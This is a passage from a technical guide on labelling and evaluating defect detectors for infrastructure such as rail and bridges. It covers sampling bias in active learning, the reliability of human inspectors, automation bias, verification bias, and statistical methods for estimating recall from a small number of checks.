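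The cause was sampling bias. All four states were about equally common, but significant damage made up most of the labels after fewer than 50 inspections and about 80% at its peak. The study's costs explain this imbalance. Waiting is still cheaper when there is significant damage, but repair is cheaper when there is total failure, so the label matters most when the classifier cannot tell these two states apart. If they are the only possibilities, an inspection is worth its cost when the chance of total failure is between roughly 13% and 23%. About four in five of those inspections would find significant damage, which is close to the share in the study.

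The classifier was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each state by a bell-shaped distribution of readings and by how common the state is. When the training set is full of examples of significant damage, the model overestimates how common that state is and misclassifies readings near the boundary. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a state with few labels gets a wide distribution, so the model may assign an unusual reading to it with high confidence. If inspectors have rarely sampled the undamaged state, the model could classify extreme damage as undamaged.

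Their second dataset comes from the Z24 bridge, a concrete road bridge in Switzerland that researchers monitored for a year and deliberately damaged before its demolition. It has 3,932 readings of the bridge's natural frequencies, with damage from reading 3,476 onwards. They again used half of the readings for training, starting with about six labels. Here they assumed costs of 100 for a repair, 30 for an inspection and 1,000 for advanced damage. Decisions again improved faster than with random inspections and then gradually got worse.

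The inspections fell in different places this time. With a possible loss of 1,000, repair is worth its cost even for early damage, so telling early from advanced damage would not change the decision. The rule rarely triggered inspections for advanced damage. Inspections were most frequent around reading 1,600, where the bridge was sound but the readings were close to the threshold for repair. Changing the cost figures can therefore change which labels the next model gets, even if the detector and the data stay the same.

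To correct the bias, Hughes and colleagues first added machine labels for the readings that nobody had inspected. This worked well on the artificial data, where the four states returned to about a quarter of the training set each, the system requested fewer inspections, and the late decline disappeared. On the bridge data, it led to worse decisions than leaving the bias uncorrected. The bridge readings do not form bell-shaped clouds, so the model produced biased labels and then learned from them.

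On the artificial data, replacing the mixture model with a relevance vector machine reduced the number of inspections, slightly improved decisions and avoided the late decline. A relevance vector machine learns only the boundaries between states, so its training set doesn't need to reflect how common each state is. Its predictions were also uncertain for readings far from its training data, which gives those readings a high EVPI and prompts an inspection. Hughes and colleagues report that these classifiers had excellent resistance to sampling bias overall.

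The tests support using decision value to get useful labels early, when there are few. They are weaker evidence of how much a real operator would save, because the costs were invented, the inspections were always right, and the model was given the rates at which the structures decay. The diagnosis suggests an easy precaution, which Hughes and colleagues did not test. Randomly chosen checks could be used to estimate how common each state is, and targeted checks only to learn the boundaries between states.

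### Why a skipped check is hard to recover

Software that works through a stored collection can rank the same items again after each retraining, but a monitoring system has to decide whether to query a label as readings arrive. Clarkson, Bull and colleagues (2024) point out in *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* that if the system does not query a label then, it cannot get that label later.

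Their own case, a study of seven nominally identical cutting tools, shows why. They used the roughness of the cut surface as a sign of wear. In the original experiment, researchers stopped after every four passes to measure the tool and the workpiece. If they had skipped a measurement, the next pass would have worn the tool further, and they could no longer have measured its earlier state. Likewise, a crew that visits a rail in June cannot find out how long a crack was in March.

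An expert can still return to the recording if the operator kept it, but it may not settle the question. The loss matters most in the early months, because the model that selects which checks to skip is still poorly trained.

Clarkson and colleagues use each inspection of one tool to improve predictions for the others. Their model allows small differences between the seven tools but assumes that they all wear in related ways. They report fewer inspections and a lower expected cost than with separate models and uninformed inspections, with no loss of predictive performance.

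Later inspections can also fill some gaps in the labels. One method that Hughes and colleagues used to add machine labels works backwards from pairs of inspections. If an inspector finds a structure sound in March and again in June, and nobody repaired it in between, the method can label all three months as sound, assuming that damage never heals by itself. If the June visit finds damage, the method has to estimate when it began, and a wrong assumption about how fast damage grows will produce wrong labels. The operator also needs complete repair records, because if a repair in April goes unrecorded, the method could label a month of real damage as sound.

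### Accepting machine labels with a limit on errors

Whichever rule picks the checks, most windows remain unchecked, and an operator may still want to train on some of their machine labels. *Threshold-based auto-labelling* retrains a model in rounds and accepts the labels whose confidence exceeds a cut-off estimated from expert-labelled data. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, propose a method called conformal labelling, which limits the expected share of wrong labels among those it accepts. It works with a fixed model:

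1. Experts label a random sample of n items, the calibration set. The model labels the same items, and n₀ of its labels turn out to be wrong.
2. The model gives every item an uncertainty score, such as one minus its highest class probability.
3. The software compares each of the m remaining items with the n₀ known mistakes. The item's p-value is roughly the share of those mistakes that had lower uncertainty. A p-value of 0.05 means that the model was surer of this label than of about 95% of its known mistakes.
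4. The software sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position j at which the p-value is no more than αj(n + 1)/(m(n₀ + 1)), where α is the target error rate. It accepts the labels up to that position and leaves the rest for experts or another method.

Suppose experts check 1,000 items and find 200 wrong labels, and 10,000 items remain. About 2,000 of the remaining labels should also be wrong. The p-values are constructed so that about 20% of wrong labels fall below 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.2 would accept about 400 of them. If 4,000 labels pass, about 10% of those are wrong. The formula in step 4 finds the highest cut-off that keeps the estimated share of wrong labels within the target.

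In one test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the model got 22.9% of labels wrong. With 1,000 calibration items and a 10% target for errors among accepted labels, conformal labelling accepted 72.8% of the labels, and 9.98% of those were wrong. With a weaker model that got 40.4% wrong, it accepted only 29.9%. In another ImageNet test, a plain confidence threshold aimed at the same target was stricter than necessary. Only 3.9% of the labels it accepted were wrong, but it kept 67% of the correct labels, while conformal labelling kept 80%.

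Huang and colleagues also retrained three classifiers once on the accepted labels. Accuracy on artificial data rose by 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points. They did not test the obvious alternative of adding the 2,000 expert-labelled calibration items to the 2,000 items in the original training set.

The limit on wrong labels applies to the average over many runs. In a test on exam questions with a 10% target and 1,000 calibration items, 48% of runs exceeded the target, usually slightly, and one run in ten had more than 11.4% wrong labels. With 10 calibration items, one run in ten had more than 21.4%. The limit also applies to all accepted labels together, so one group of items can exceed it even when the overall error rate is within it. Huang and colleagues suggest running the method separately for each group, which requires a calibration set for each.

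The error rate is not guaranteed if the calibration items and the remaining items come from different distributions. When Huang and colleagues calibrated on normal photographs and labelled brightened ones, about 11.7% of the accepted labels were wrong against a target of 10%. The excess was modest, but brightening is a mild change compared with a new sensor or an unfamiliar kind of damage. Retraining can also push errors above the target. In a test with repeated rounds on handwritten digits, 5.6% of accepted labels were wrong against a target of 5%. Colander, a threshold-based method designed for such rounds, kept errors to 3.5% but labelled 84% of the items instead of 94%. It adds a safety margin to its estimated error but has no formal guarantee.

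Rare defects create a more basic difficulty, because a random calibration set may contain none of them. Suppose the operator uses its 322 spare reviews as a random calibration set for the unflagged windows, with a target of 1% wrong labels. There is about a 94% chance that none of the 322 contains a missed defect. With no known mistakes to compare against, the p-values become random numbers, and the formula accepts every label once α(n + 1) reaches 1. Here α(n + 1) is 3.23, so the formula would accept every label. Huang and colleagues saw the same jump in a coding test with a 1% target. In runs where the calibration set contained no errors, the method kept 2% of the correct labels with 50 calibration items and all of them with 100.

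The operator would thus meet the target while storing every remaining unflagged window as sound, including the 20 with defects. A limit on the share of defects labelled "sound" would be more useful, but calibrating it requires a representative set of confirmed defects. Most confirmed defects come from windows the detector had already flagged.

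## Designing the expert's review and testing its reliability

Experts who review alerts also make mistakes. Suppose in the running example they dismiss 10% of the true alerts and confirm 5% of the false ones. They then confirm 162 of the 180 defects that the detector flagged and about 50 of the 998 false alerts. The detector's recall is still 90%, but the detector and the experts together catch only 162 of the 200 defects, or 81%. The experts' reviews add about 212 "confirmed defect" labels to the records, and about 24% of those labels are wrong.

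These experts are right about 94% of alerts, so a manager who tracked only their overall accuracy would have little reason to worry. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If a crew goes to the site of a wrongly confirmed alert and finds sound track, someone can correct the label. Nobody inspects the site after an alert is wrongly dismissed, so the defect remains in the track and is still recorded as "sound".

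### How reliable inspectors are

The 10% and 5% error rates are invented. Caltrans, California's transport department, calls human visual inspection the de facto way to find cracks in steel bridges, and trials on such bridges suggest that real error rates can be much higher.

In 2001 the US Federal Highway Administration summarised its study *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, in which 49 state inspectors carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges. Routine inspections produced an average of four or five different condition ratings for each part, such as the deck, and a statistical model predicted that only 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the part's average. In-depth inspections are meant to find specific defects, but only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified crack indications. Inspectors who noted small defects on one bridge tended to note them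 on others too, so an operator might benefit from matching reviewers to the kinds of defect they are good at finding.

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) tested crack detection more directly. At Purdue University, 30 working inspectors used a lift to examine 147 painted steel specimens with 70 known cracks. They found 65% of the cracks on average, but individual results ranged from 22 of the 70 to 60. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks in places with no known defect. Inspectors who made more of these false calls did not find more of the known cracks, so the differences in detection were not just due to some inspectors being readier to report a crack.

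Inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting a one-inch crack, and the chance reached 90% only at 5.5 inches. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of them 3.25 inches long. More experienced inspectors did slightly worse, if anything. Most inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, which may partly explain why experience did not help.

Some of the test conditions probably improved the inspectors' results, because the inspectors knew they were being tested and cracks were far more common than on a bridge in service. In another part of the trial, on unpainted weathering steel, 11 inspectors found only 11% of the cracks. That figure is probably too low, because rust had gradually covered cracks that traffic would have kept fresh on a real bridge.

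Results still vary when inspectors review images at a desk. Campbell's *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members* also compared hands-on inspection with drone-assisted inspection of the same specimens, 19 times at a desk and four times in the field. Results again varied widely, which suggests that a lot depends on the inspector, whatever the method.

An expert's accuracy also depends on the signal. Sobot (2025), in *Deep learning with human oversight for time-series data*, a thesis from the University of Strathclyde, asked three experts to mark when certain appliances were running in recordings of a household's total electricity use. Separate meters on the appliances showed when they were actually running. One expert found the washing machine in 46 of the 71 windows in which it ran (65%) in a house with a lot of background noise, and in 78 of 82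 (95%) in a quieter house. In the noisy house, the same expert found the microwave in only 26 of 56 cases (46%). The software had mostly picked windows that were hard for it to classify, so these rates would probably be better on ordinary windows. Even so, the operator needs each reviewer's error rates for each sensor and type of defect, rather than one overall score per reviewer.

### Rare defects and long queues

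People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on human bias when AI systems pass cases to people, cites visual search experiments on this effect by Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors. Newly trained airport screeners showed the effect too. One of the experiments, from 2010, separated two criteria that shift with prevalence, namely how readily a person calls an object a target and how soon the person stops looking. A track reviewer who rarely sees cracks might therefore close the image sooner and demand more evidence before calling a mark a crack.

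In the running example, about 15% of alerts are real, but a reviewer who audited only random unflagged windows would see a defect about once every 15 months. The prevalence effect therefore threatens the audit more than the review of alerts. If the operator shuffles flagged windows and audit windows into one queue, 12% of the windows in it contain defects, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking.

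In a field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorted images of white blood cells into blasts, which are immature cells, and other cells. They received feedback on some images with known answers. The study varied the share of blasts among those images while keeping the share among the other images the same, to examine the effect on people's decisions and on the models trained on their labels.

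Making reviewers readier to see defects also makes them confirm more false alerts. Suppose including a higher proportion of known defects in the review halves the share of true alerts that reviewers dismiss, from 10% to 5%, but raises the share of false alerts that they confirm from 5% to 8%. Overall recall would rise from 81% to about 86%, but the share of "defect" labels that are wrong would rise from 24% to 32%. This might be worthwhile if crews visit every confirmed alert and correct the labels, but not if the labels go straight into training.

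*Alarm fatigue*, a loss of attention or trust after many false alarms, could also make reviewers dismiss real defects. Limiting their workload is an obvious remedy, though the bridge trials support this only indirectly. The Federal Highway Administration reports that inspectors' ratings correlated with how rushed they were, among other factors. In the Purdue trial, each extra minute of inspection was associated with a rise of 0.06 percentage points in the chance of finding a crack. If the relationship is causal, adding an hour to the average of four would raise that chance by about four points. Campbell and colleagues also recommend enough time, regular feedback and rotation of inspectors, but they did not test these measures.

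A daily limit on reviews also reduces capacity. The 1,500 monthly reviews come to 75 a day over 20 working days. If the operator capped them at 60 a day, it could do 1,200 a month, with only 22 left after reviewing the alerts. It would then have to hire reviewers, accept fewer alerts or nearly give up the random audit.

### Showing or hiding the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring work, people both follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system does not flag. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A review screen that takes one click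 to confirm but requires a written reason to reject could therefore produce wrong labels by itself, so both answers should take the same effort.

Qualified people working on familiar tasks seem less prone to automation bias. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four did not. All four that did not find it used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. Three studies that found the bias among experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

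*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a military experiment in which participants identified an object, saw advice and could then change their answer. By the study's measure, the rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. But the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook what the machine fails to flag, which may be more dangerous for infrastructure than following wrong advice.

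Hiding the machine's answer altogether would also lose its benefits. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looking for visual defects in video games were more accurate with AI help, but their accuracy fell when the AI described or classified a defect wrongly. Giving testers more background knowledge reduced some of the harm. In a factory trial reported in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026), operators inspected kitchen hoods with the help of a defect detector that was about 85% accurate, and they looked at the part 82% less often. The paper treats this as a lighter visual workload, which it may be, but an operator who looks less often also has fewer chances to notice a scratch that the camera missed.

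A compromise is to record the expert's answer before and after showing them the machine's score. The operator can then count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one. Sobot's labelling screen instead showed the model's prediction over the electricity signal from the start. This may have helped the experts, but it makes their labels less useful as an independent check on the model.

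Hiding the detector's score achieves little if the queue contains only alerts, because the reviewer knows that the detector flagged every window. The mixed queue also solves this problem by presenting 1,178 alerts and 322 unflagged windows in random order, so reviewers cannot tell from a window's presence in the queue whether the detector flagged it.

### When nobody has decided yet

The operator has to decide how to treat alerts that are waiting for review. It can treat an alert as valid until an expert overturns it, as under one US rule, or not act on it until an expert confirms it. Suppose reviewers reach only half of this month's 1,178 alerts. Requiring confirmation would leave about 90 flagged defects without a response, while treating unreviewed alerts as valid would have crews respond to all 90 but also to about 499 false alerts.

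An operator can treat an unreviewed alert as a defect when scheduling work and still leave the alert's data window out of the training data. If the operator stored every unreviewed alert as a defect, 85% of those labels would be wrong.

*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), a guide to visual inspection with machine learning, suggests a different default for factories that have no labelled data yet. The software stores every image as "OK" unless the operator marks a defect. Once there are a few examples of each type of defect, a model proposes labels and the operator corrects them. In a simulation with steel surfaces, building a set of 975 images required labelling about 460 by hand. But the simulation took the operator's answers from an already labelled dataset, so the operator never overlooked a defect or accepted a wrong suggestion. On a real production line, every overlooked defect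 would go into the training data as "OK".

Reviewers also need a way to say that they don't know. Many inspectors in the Purdue trial wrote "possible" or "probable" crack although they were told to record only cracks, and these notes counted as false calls where there was no known defect. An "unsure" button would keep such cases out of both classes. Suppose reviewers in the running example used it for half of the alerts they would otherwise get wrong and 5% of those they would get right. About 89 alerts would then be "unsure", and the share of "defect" labels that are wrong would fall from 24% to 14%. Accurate field checks of the "unsure" alerts would find 17 defects and raise overall recall from 81% to about 86%.

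The windows that experts mark "unsure" are likely to include faint cracks. If these windows were left out of training permanently, the model would learn only from obvious cracks. An "unsure" label should therefore lead to a field check, another measurement or a look at the next recording, and the window can enter training once the label is settled.

### A second reader or a second model

The table compares ways to review the running example's alerts. It assumes that each reader has the same error rates as before, that readers make their mistakes independently, and that a site visit always settles a disagreement correctly.

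| Review method | Reviews | Visits to settle disagreements | Defects confirmed | Wrong "defect" labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reader | 1,178 | 0 | 162 | 24% |
| Both of two readers must confirm | 1,390 | 0 | 146 | 1.7% |
| Either of two readers can confirm | 2,144 | 0 | 178 | 35% |
| Second reader for confirmed alerts only, visits for disagreements | 1,390 | 64 | 162 | 1.5% |
| Two readers for every alert, visits for disagreements | 2,356 | 127 | 178 | 1.4% |

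Having two readers review every alert gives the best result but takes far more than the 1,500 reviews available. Having a second reader check only the confirmed alerts fits within that limit and removes nearly all the wrong "defect" labels, but it recovers none of the 18 defects that the first reader dismissed. The second reader could spend the remaining 110 reviews on dismissed alerts. A random selection would turn up about two defects, and choosing the alerts with the highest detector scores would probably find more.

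The second reader must not see the first reader's answer, or the two answers will not be independent. If two inspectors each find 65% of cracks independently, together they find 88%. But even blind readers will make some of the same errors. Everyone in the Purdue trial missed the same three cracks, so all 30 inspectors together found no more than 67 of the 70. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* makes a similar point about rare events, where a bias that labellers share can survive when their answers are combined. The case for blind second reading in infrastructure seems to rest more on calculations like the one above than on direct trials.

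Site visits can also be wrong. If crews checked only by eye and found 65% of cracks, they would see only 105 of the 162 real defects that one reader had confirmed. Relabeling the other 57 as "sound" would make the training data worse than before the visits. The record should therefore state how the crew checked, because "nothing visible" is much weaker evidence than an ultrasonic test that finds no defect.

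Software can do part of the second reader's job. In the steel-surface test of *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework*, two models with different designs, initially trained on different halves of the data, classified each image. An image went to a person if the models disagreed, if either model's uncertainty was too high, or if the brightness was outside set limits. To measure uncertainty, the software ran the same image through a model several times, randomly switching off some of the model's connections each time, and recorded how much the answers varied.

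In the final test, only six wrongly classified images escaped all the warnings, and two of these showed defects. The same test images had earlier guided improvements to the models, so the result may be optimistic. In the earlier round, the warnings left people with 1,665 images to check, roughly a quarter of the set judging by the percentages in the paper. The improved models presumably raised fewer warnings, but a quarter of the windows in the running example would be 25,000 a month. An infrastructure operator could more easily use a second model to choose which dismissed alerts to check again. The two models can still make the same errors, particularly if they learned from the same experts' mistakes, so the guide also recommends that a person check random predictions regularly, for example once per shift.

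### Known test items in the queue

The operator cannot tell from ordinary records how often reviewers are wrong. To measure this, it can mix windows whose condition it already knows into the ones sent for review, without telling reviewers which they are. These windows test only the reviewers, because testing the detector requires test defects that the detector scores before reviewers see them.

Suppose the operator adds 50 known defects and 50 known sound windows a month, which takes 100 of the 322 spare reviews. If reviewers dismiss five of the defects, the estimated dismissal rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. After six months at the same rate, with 30 of 300 dismissed, the interval narrows to between 7% and 14%. Comparing individual reviewers or types of defect takes longer.

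The choice of items matters as much as their number. Known defects tend to be easier to spot than the ones people overlook, because somebody has already found them, so a test that uses them will make reviewers look better than they are. Purdue avoided this problem by making artificial cracks, which is why its trial could include three that nobody found. The sound items should include alerts that a thorough field check has shown to be false, because plain track is too easy to dismiss.

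Campbell and colleagues recommend that bridge inspectors pass a practical test of this kind, and outline several possible pass marks. A simple one is finding 70% of cracks, though the average inspector in their trial would fail it. A graduated scale could require finding 50% of cracks under an inch, 65% of those between one and three inches, and 80% of longer ones. The pass mark could also depend on how dangerous the type of crack is, or take false calls into account. They consider their data too limited and variable to set a standard yet. For alert review, a pass mark that accounts for false calls makes the most sense, because a reviewer who confirmed every alert would otherwise get a perfect score.

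### Weighting doubtful labels and sending them back

Labels that reviewers are less sure of can also count for less in training. Sobot asked experts to rate their confidence in each label as low, medium or high, and gave these ratings values of k = 1, 2 and 3. In a batch of N labels, the weight of a label is

weight = N × k / (sum of all k in the batch).

The average weight is then always 1, and a high-confidence label counts three times as much as a low-confidence one. If reviewers in the running example gave low confidence to all 50 wrong "defect" labels and high confidence to all 162 right ones, the wrong labels would carry 9% of the weight instead of 24%. If their confidence were unrelated to whether they were right, the wrong labels would still carry 24%.

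Real experts fell in between. In the noisy house, weighting improved the models for the microwave and the washing machine, because the experts had marked many of their mistakes as doubtful. It made the kettle model slightly worse, probably because the experts were confident about a few of their mistakes. In the quieter house, it made almost no difference. Weighting also poses a risk for defect detection that the thesis does not test. Experts are likely to give faint cracks low confidence even when the label is right, so the model would learn least from the cracks that are hardest to find.

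Sobot also tested a way to find wrong labels. After training on a new label, the software compares the label with the model's output for that window and sends the window back to the expert if the two hardly overlap. In a simulation in which 30% of the windows with a running appliance could lose their label, this improved the models for all four appliances. The simulated expert always gave the right answer the second time. Real experts may repeat their mistake, so sending the window to someone else would be safer.

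These remedies have so far been tested only on household electricity. The thesis also covers an application closer to infrastructure, microseismic monitoring, which detects tiny earthquakes caused by pumping fluid underground. When a detector was moved to a well with different instruments, training it on labels for 17% of the new windows raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.36 to 0.68. But that experiment treated every label as correct, although Sobot notes elsewhere that experts often miss events when they catalogue long seismic recordings.

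In alert review, sending labels back to the expert would probably work better for catching wrongly dismissed defects than wrongly confirmed windows. The detector gave high scores to the 18 wrongly dismissed defects. If a score stays high after retraining on the label "sound", that conflict is a good reason to look again. The 50 wrongly confirmed windows also had high scores, so their labels match the model's output and the software would not send them back. To find these mistakes, the operator needs a second reader, a model trained on different data, or a crew's report from the site.

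## Estimating what the detector misses

Reviewers who check only alerts can measure the detector's precision but not its recall, which also depends on how many defects are among the unflagged windows. In the running example, an operator who used only the checked windows would count 180 defects, all of them flagged, and report a recall of 100%.

### Verification bias and the usual correction

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when patients with a positive screening result get the definitive test, such as a biopsy, more often than patients with a negative result. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

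Precision is less vulnerable to bias. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it stays unbiased if doctors use only the test result to decide which patients to verify, but not if they also use other information about the patients. Likewise, if reviewers with a backlog open the most worrying pictures first, the precision they measure will probably be too high.

Begg and Greenes proposed the usual correction for recall. It treats the checked items in each group as typical of that group:

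recall = F / (F + U)

Here F is the number of flagged items multiplied by the share of checked flagged items that have a defect, and U is the same product for unflagged items. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of these have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have the disease. Among the biopsied patients alone, recall is 50 out of 55, or 91%. With the correction, F is about 67 and U is 50, so recall falls to 57%.

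The correction assumes that the decision to check an item depends only on the test result. This assumption fails when a railway crew visits an unflagged site because a driver reported a rough ride. If crews visit ten such sites and find four defects, the formula gives an estimate that 40% of unflagged windows, about 39,500, contain defects.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends verifying a random share of the negatives. The prostate-screening study it analyses did not do this. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had spotted a lesion. The correction would have to infer the condition of the other 220 men from his biopsy result.

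Recall estimates from random checks can also be unstable if the checks find few misses. In the example with 500 patients, finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. In one published study that Cronin and Vickers examined, a test for human papillomavirus had a corrected recall of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A study of heart scans had a much more stable estimate because it found 32 misses. Finding 25 or 40 would have changed its recall of 65% by only about three points. The operator in the running example finds a miss about every 15 months, so it would need about 40 years to find 32.

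### How the choice of windows shifts the estimate

Labels that an operator collected for another purpose can make recall look too low or too high. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model with a true recall of 0.75. Recall appeared to be 0.63 when cases near the model's decision boundary were more likely to have labels, and 0.85 when easy cases were. Labels from uncertainty sampling would probably also bias the estimate downwards, since that method picks the windows the model is least sure about.

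In another simulation, positive cases were twice as likely as negative ones to have a label. Recall was unaffected, but precision appeared to be 0.86 when it was actually 0.75. This could happen on a railway if crews always report the defects they find but often forget to report trips on which they find none.

If engineers know how likely each item was to get a label, they can correct these errors by weighting each labelled item by one divided by that probability. This brought the estimates back to 0.75 in every simulation. If they don't know the probabilities, they have to estimate the weights. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) defines the ideal weight as how common a type of recording is in service divided by how common it is among the labelled recordings. Weighting can't correct for a type of window that never gets a label.

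Corbin and colleagues then simulated three hospital models that advise doctors not to order blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the models' most confident predictions are never checked against a result. This made the models' AUC appear up to 20% lower than it was, which could lead a hospital to scrap a model that works. They propose withholding a random 5% of the alerts, so that doctors order those tests as usual, and counting each of those results 20 times.

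Infrastructure alerts lead to checks instead of preventing them, so the equivalent remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged windows. With 322 checks, each checked window would be weighted to represent about 307 unflagged windows. Corbin and colleagues warn that large weights make the estimate less precise.

### What 322 random checks can show

On average, 322 random checks among the 98,822 unflagged windows find 0.07 of the 20 misses, so in most months they find none. When they find none, the *rule of three* gives the highest plausible miss rate. If a share q of the unflagged windows contains defects, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on q.

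For 322 checks, the limit is 0.93%, or about 920 misses. The operator has confirmed 180 defects, so the audit shows only that recall is above about 16%. If the audit found one miss, the estimate would rise to 307 misses, which gives a recall of 37%.

| Random checks that find no defect | Months needed | Upper limit on misses per month | Recall is above | Chance of finding none if there are 20 misses |
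|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 322 | 1 | 920 | 16% | 94% |
| 3,864 | 12 | 77 | 70% | 46% |
| 6,590 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 26% |
| 14,820 | 46 | 20 | 90% | 5% |

Even after a clean audit lasting a year, the detector could still be missing three defects in ten. Combining results from different months also assumes that the detector stayed the same. If engineers retrain it in June, the checks from January to May apply to the old version.

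Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate. If they overlook 10% of the defects in the audit sample, the upper limit rises from 920 to about 1,020 misses. False confirmations have a much larger effect. At the 5% rate assumed earlier for alerts, reviewers would report 16 defects among 322 sound windows, and the weighting would turn these into about 4,900 estimated misses. Unflagged windows should be easier to judge than false alerts, but even a 1% error rate would produce about 990. An operator should therefore send a crew, or use another measurement, to check every miss the audit appears to find.

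### Checking more windows near the threshold

*Stratified sampling* divides the windows into groups and takes a separate random sample from each. An operator can sample more heavily where it expects misses, such as just below the threshold, and weight the results by group size. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested stratified sampling on a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages. Across 1,000 repetitions, sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups gave recall estimates with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for plain random sampling.

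Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 2,000 unflagged windows with the highest scores. If the operator checks 222 of these windows and 100 of the rest each month, it finds about 1.7 misses a month, roughly 25 times as many as before. After a year it would have found about 20, and could estimate that the high-scoring windows contain 15 misses a month, with a 95% interval from about nine to 23.

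The gain comes from checking fewer of the other 96,822 windows. If a hundred checks a month find nothing there, those windows could still contain up to 2,900 misses, so for a single month the guarantee on overall recall is weaker than with plain random sampling. Stratifying by score is a good way to count near misses, but it provides little information about a type of crack that the detector scores near zero.

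*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) handles this trade-off with *defensive mixing*. It concerns database searches, but the rule carries over. For a batch of m records, each with a score A, the chance of picking a given record on each draw is

η × √A / (sum of √A over the batch) + (1 − η) / m.

The first part favours high scores, and the second gives every record some chance of being checked, however low its score. With η at one half, the operator would spread about 161 of its 322 checks evenly across all records. The operator could then still find a miss with a score near zero, but each one found would add about 614 to the estimated number of misses. Defensive mixing removes the bias against low-scoring defects, but finding them still takes many checks.

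### Combining a few expert labels with many machine labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use machine labels to narrow an estimate without trusting them. Engineers average the machine labels over a large set of N windows, then subtract the average error that the machine made on a random sample of n windows with expert labels:

estimate = average machine label − average of (machine label − expert label)

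The approximate 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(variance of the machine's errors / n + variance of the machine labels / N).

The subtraction removes the machine's average bias, so the machine's accuracy affects only the width of the interval. Suppose an operator wants to estimate the share of windows that show overgrown vegetation. The true share is 30%, and the machine is wrong on 5% of windows, equally often in each direction. With 322 expert labels alone, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Adding 100,000 machine labels reduces it to about 2.5 points.

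This advantage is lost when defects are rare. If the machine label is whether the detector raised an alert, the 998 false alerts make its errors vary more than the expert labels do, so the interval for the number of defects would be more than twice as wide as with expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this loss of precision by adding a parameter that moves the estimate between the two methods. Here, even the best setting would make the interval only about 7% narrower than with expert labels alone.

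The operator could do better by replacing each alert with the expert's verdict, so that misses are the only errors left. But a random sample of 322 windows will probably contain no misses. The formula's estimate of the error variance is then zero, and the resulting interval is about 154 to 206 defects. That happens to include the true figure of 200, but the operator would get the same interval about half the time if the detector had missed 220 defects instead of 20. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that do not rely on large samples, but with no misses in the sample these would have to be wide, for the same reason as under the rule of three.

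The method also requires the expert-labelled windows to come from the same distribution as the rest, and the model to be independent of their labels. In a self-updating system, engineers should therefore calculate the estimate before they add those labels to the training data. If they cannot spare separate labels for training and measurement, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to use the same labels for both. In its experiments, this gave narrower intervals than setting aside half of the labels for training.

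### Planting defects

An operator can estimate recall without searching for rare misses by planting defects in known locations. If it plants 60 and the detector flags 54, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 95%. This uses none of the 322 spare reviews if software removes the planted windows before they reach reviewers. The software must also keep them out of the training data, or the next version may learn to recognise the test items.

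Engineers can test a detector on known defects by damaging a disused piece of track, or by adding the signature of a recorded crack to the signal from undamaged track. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a method similar to the second in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, injecting echoes from a simulated target into real sea recordings. Adding a signal is cheap and safe, but it tests only the software, so it would not reveal that a dirty lens or a loose fibre prevents the sensor from recording cracks at all.

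The result applies only to defects like the planted ones. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the detector finds four of the 24 defects of one rare type and all 176 of the others. An operator that plants only common types will measure a recall of 100%.

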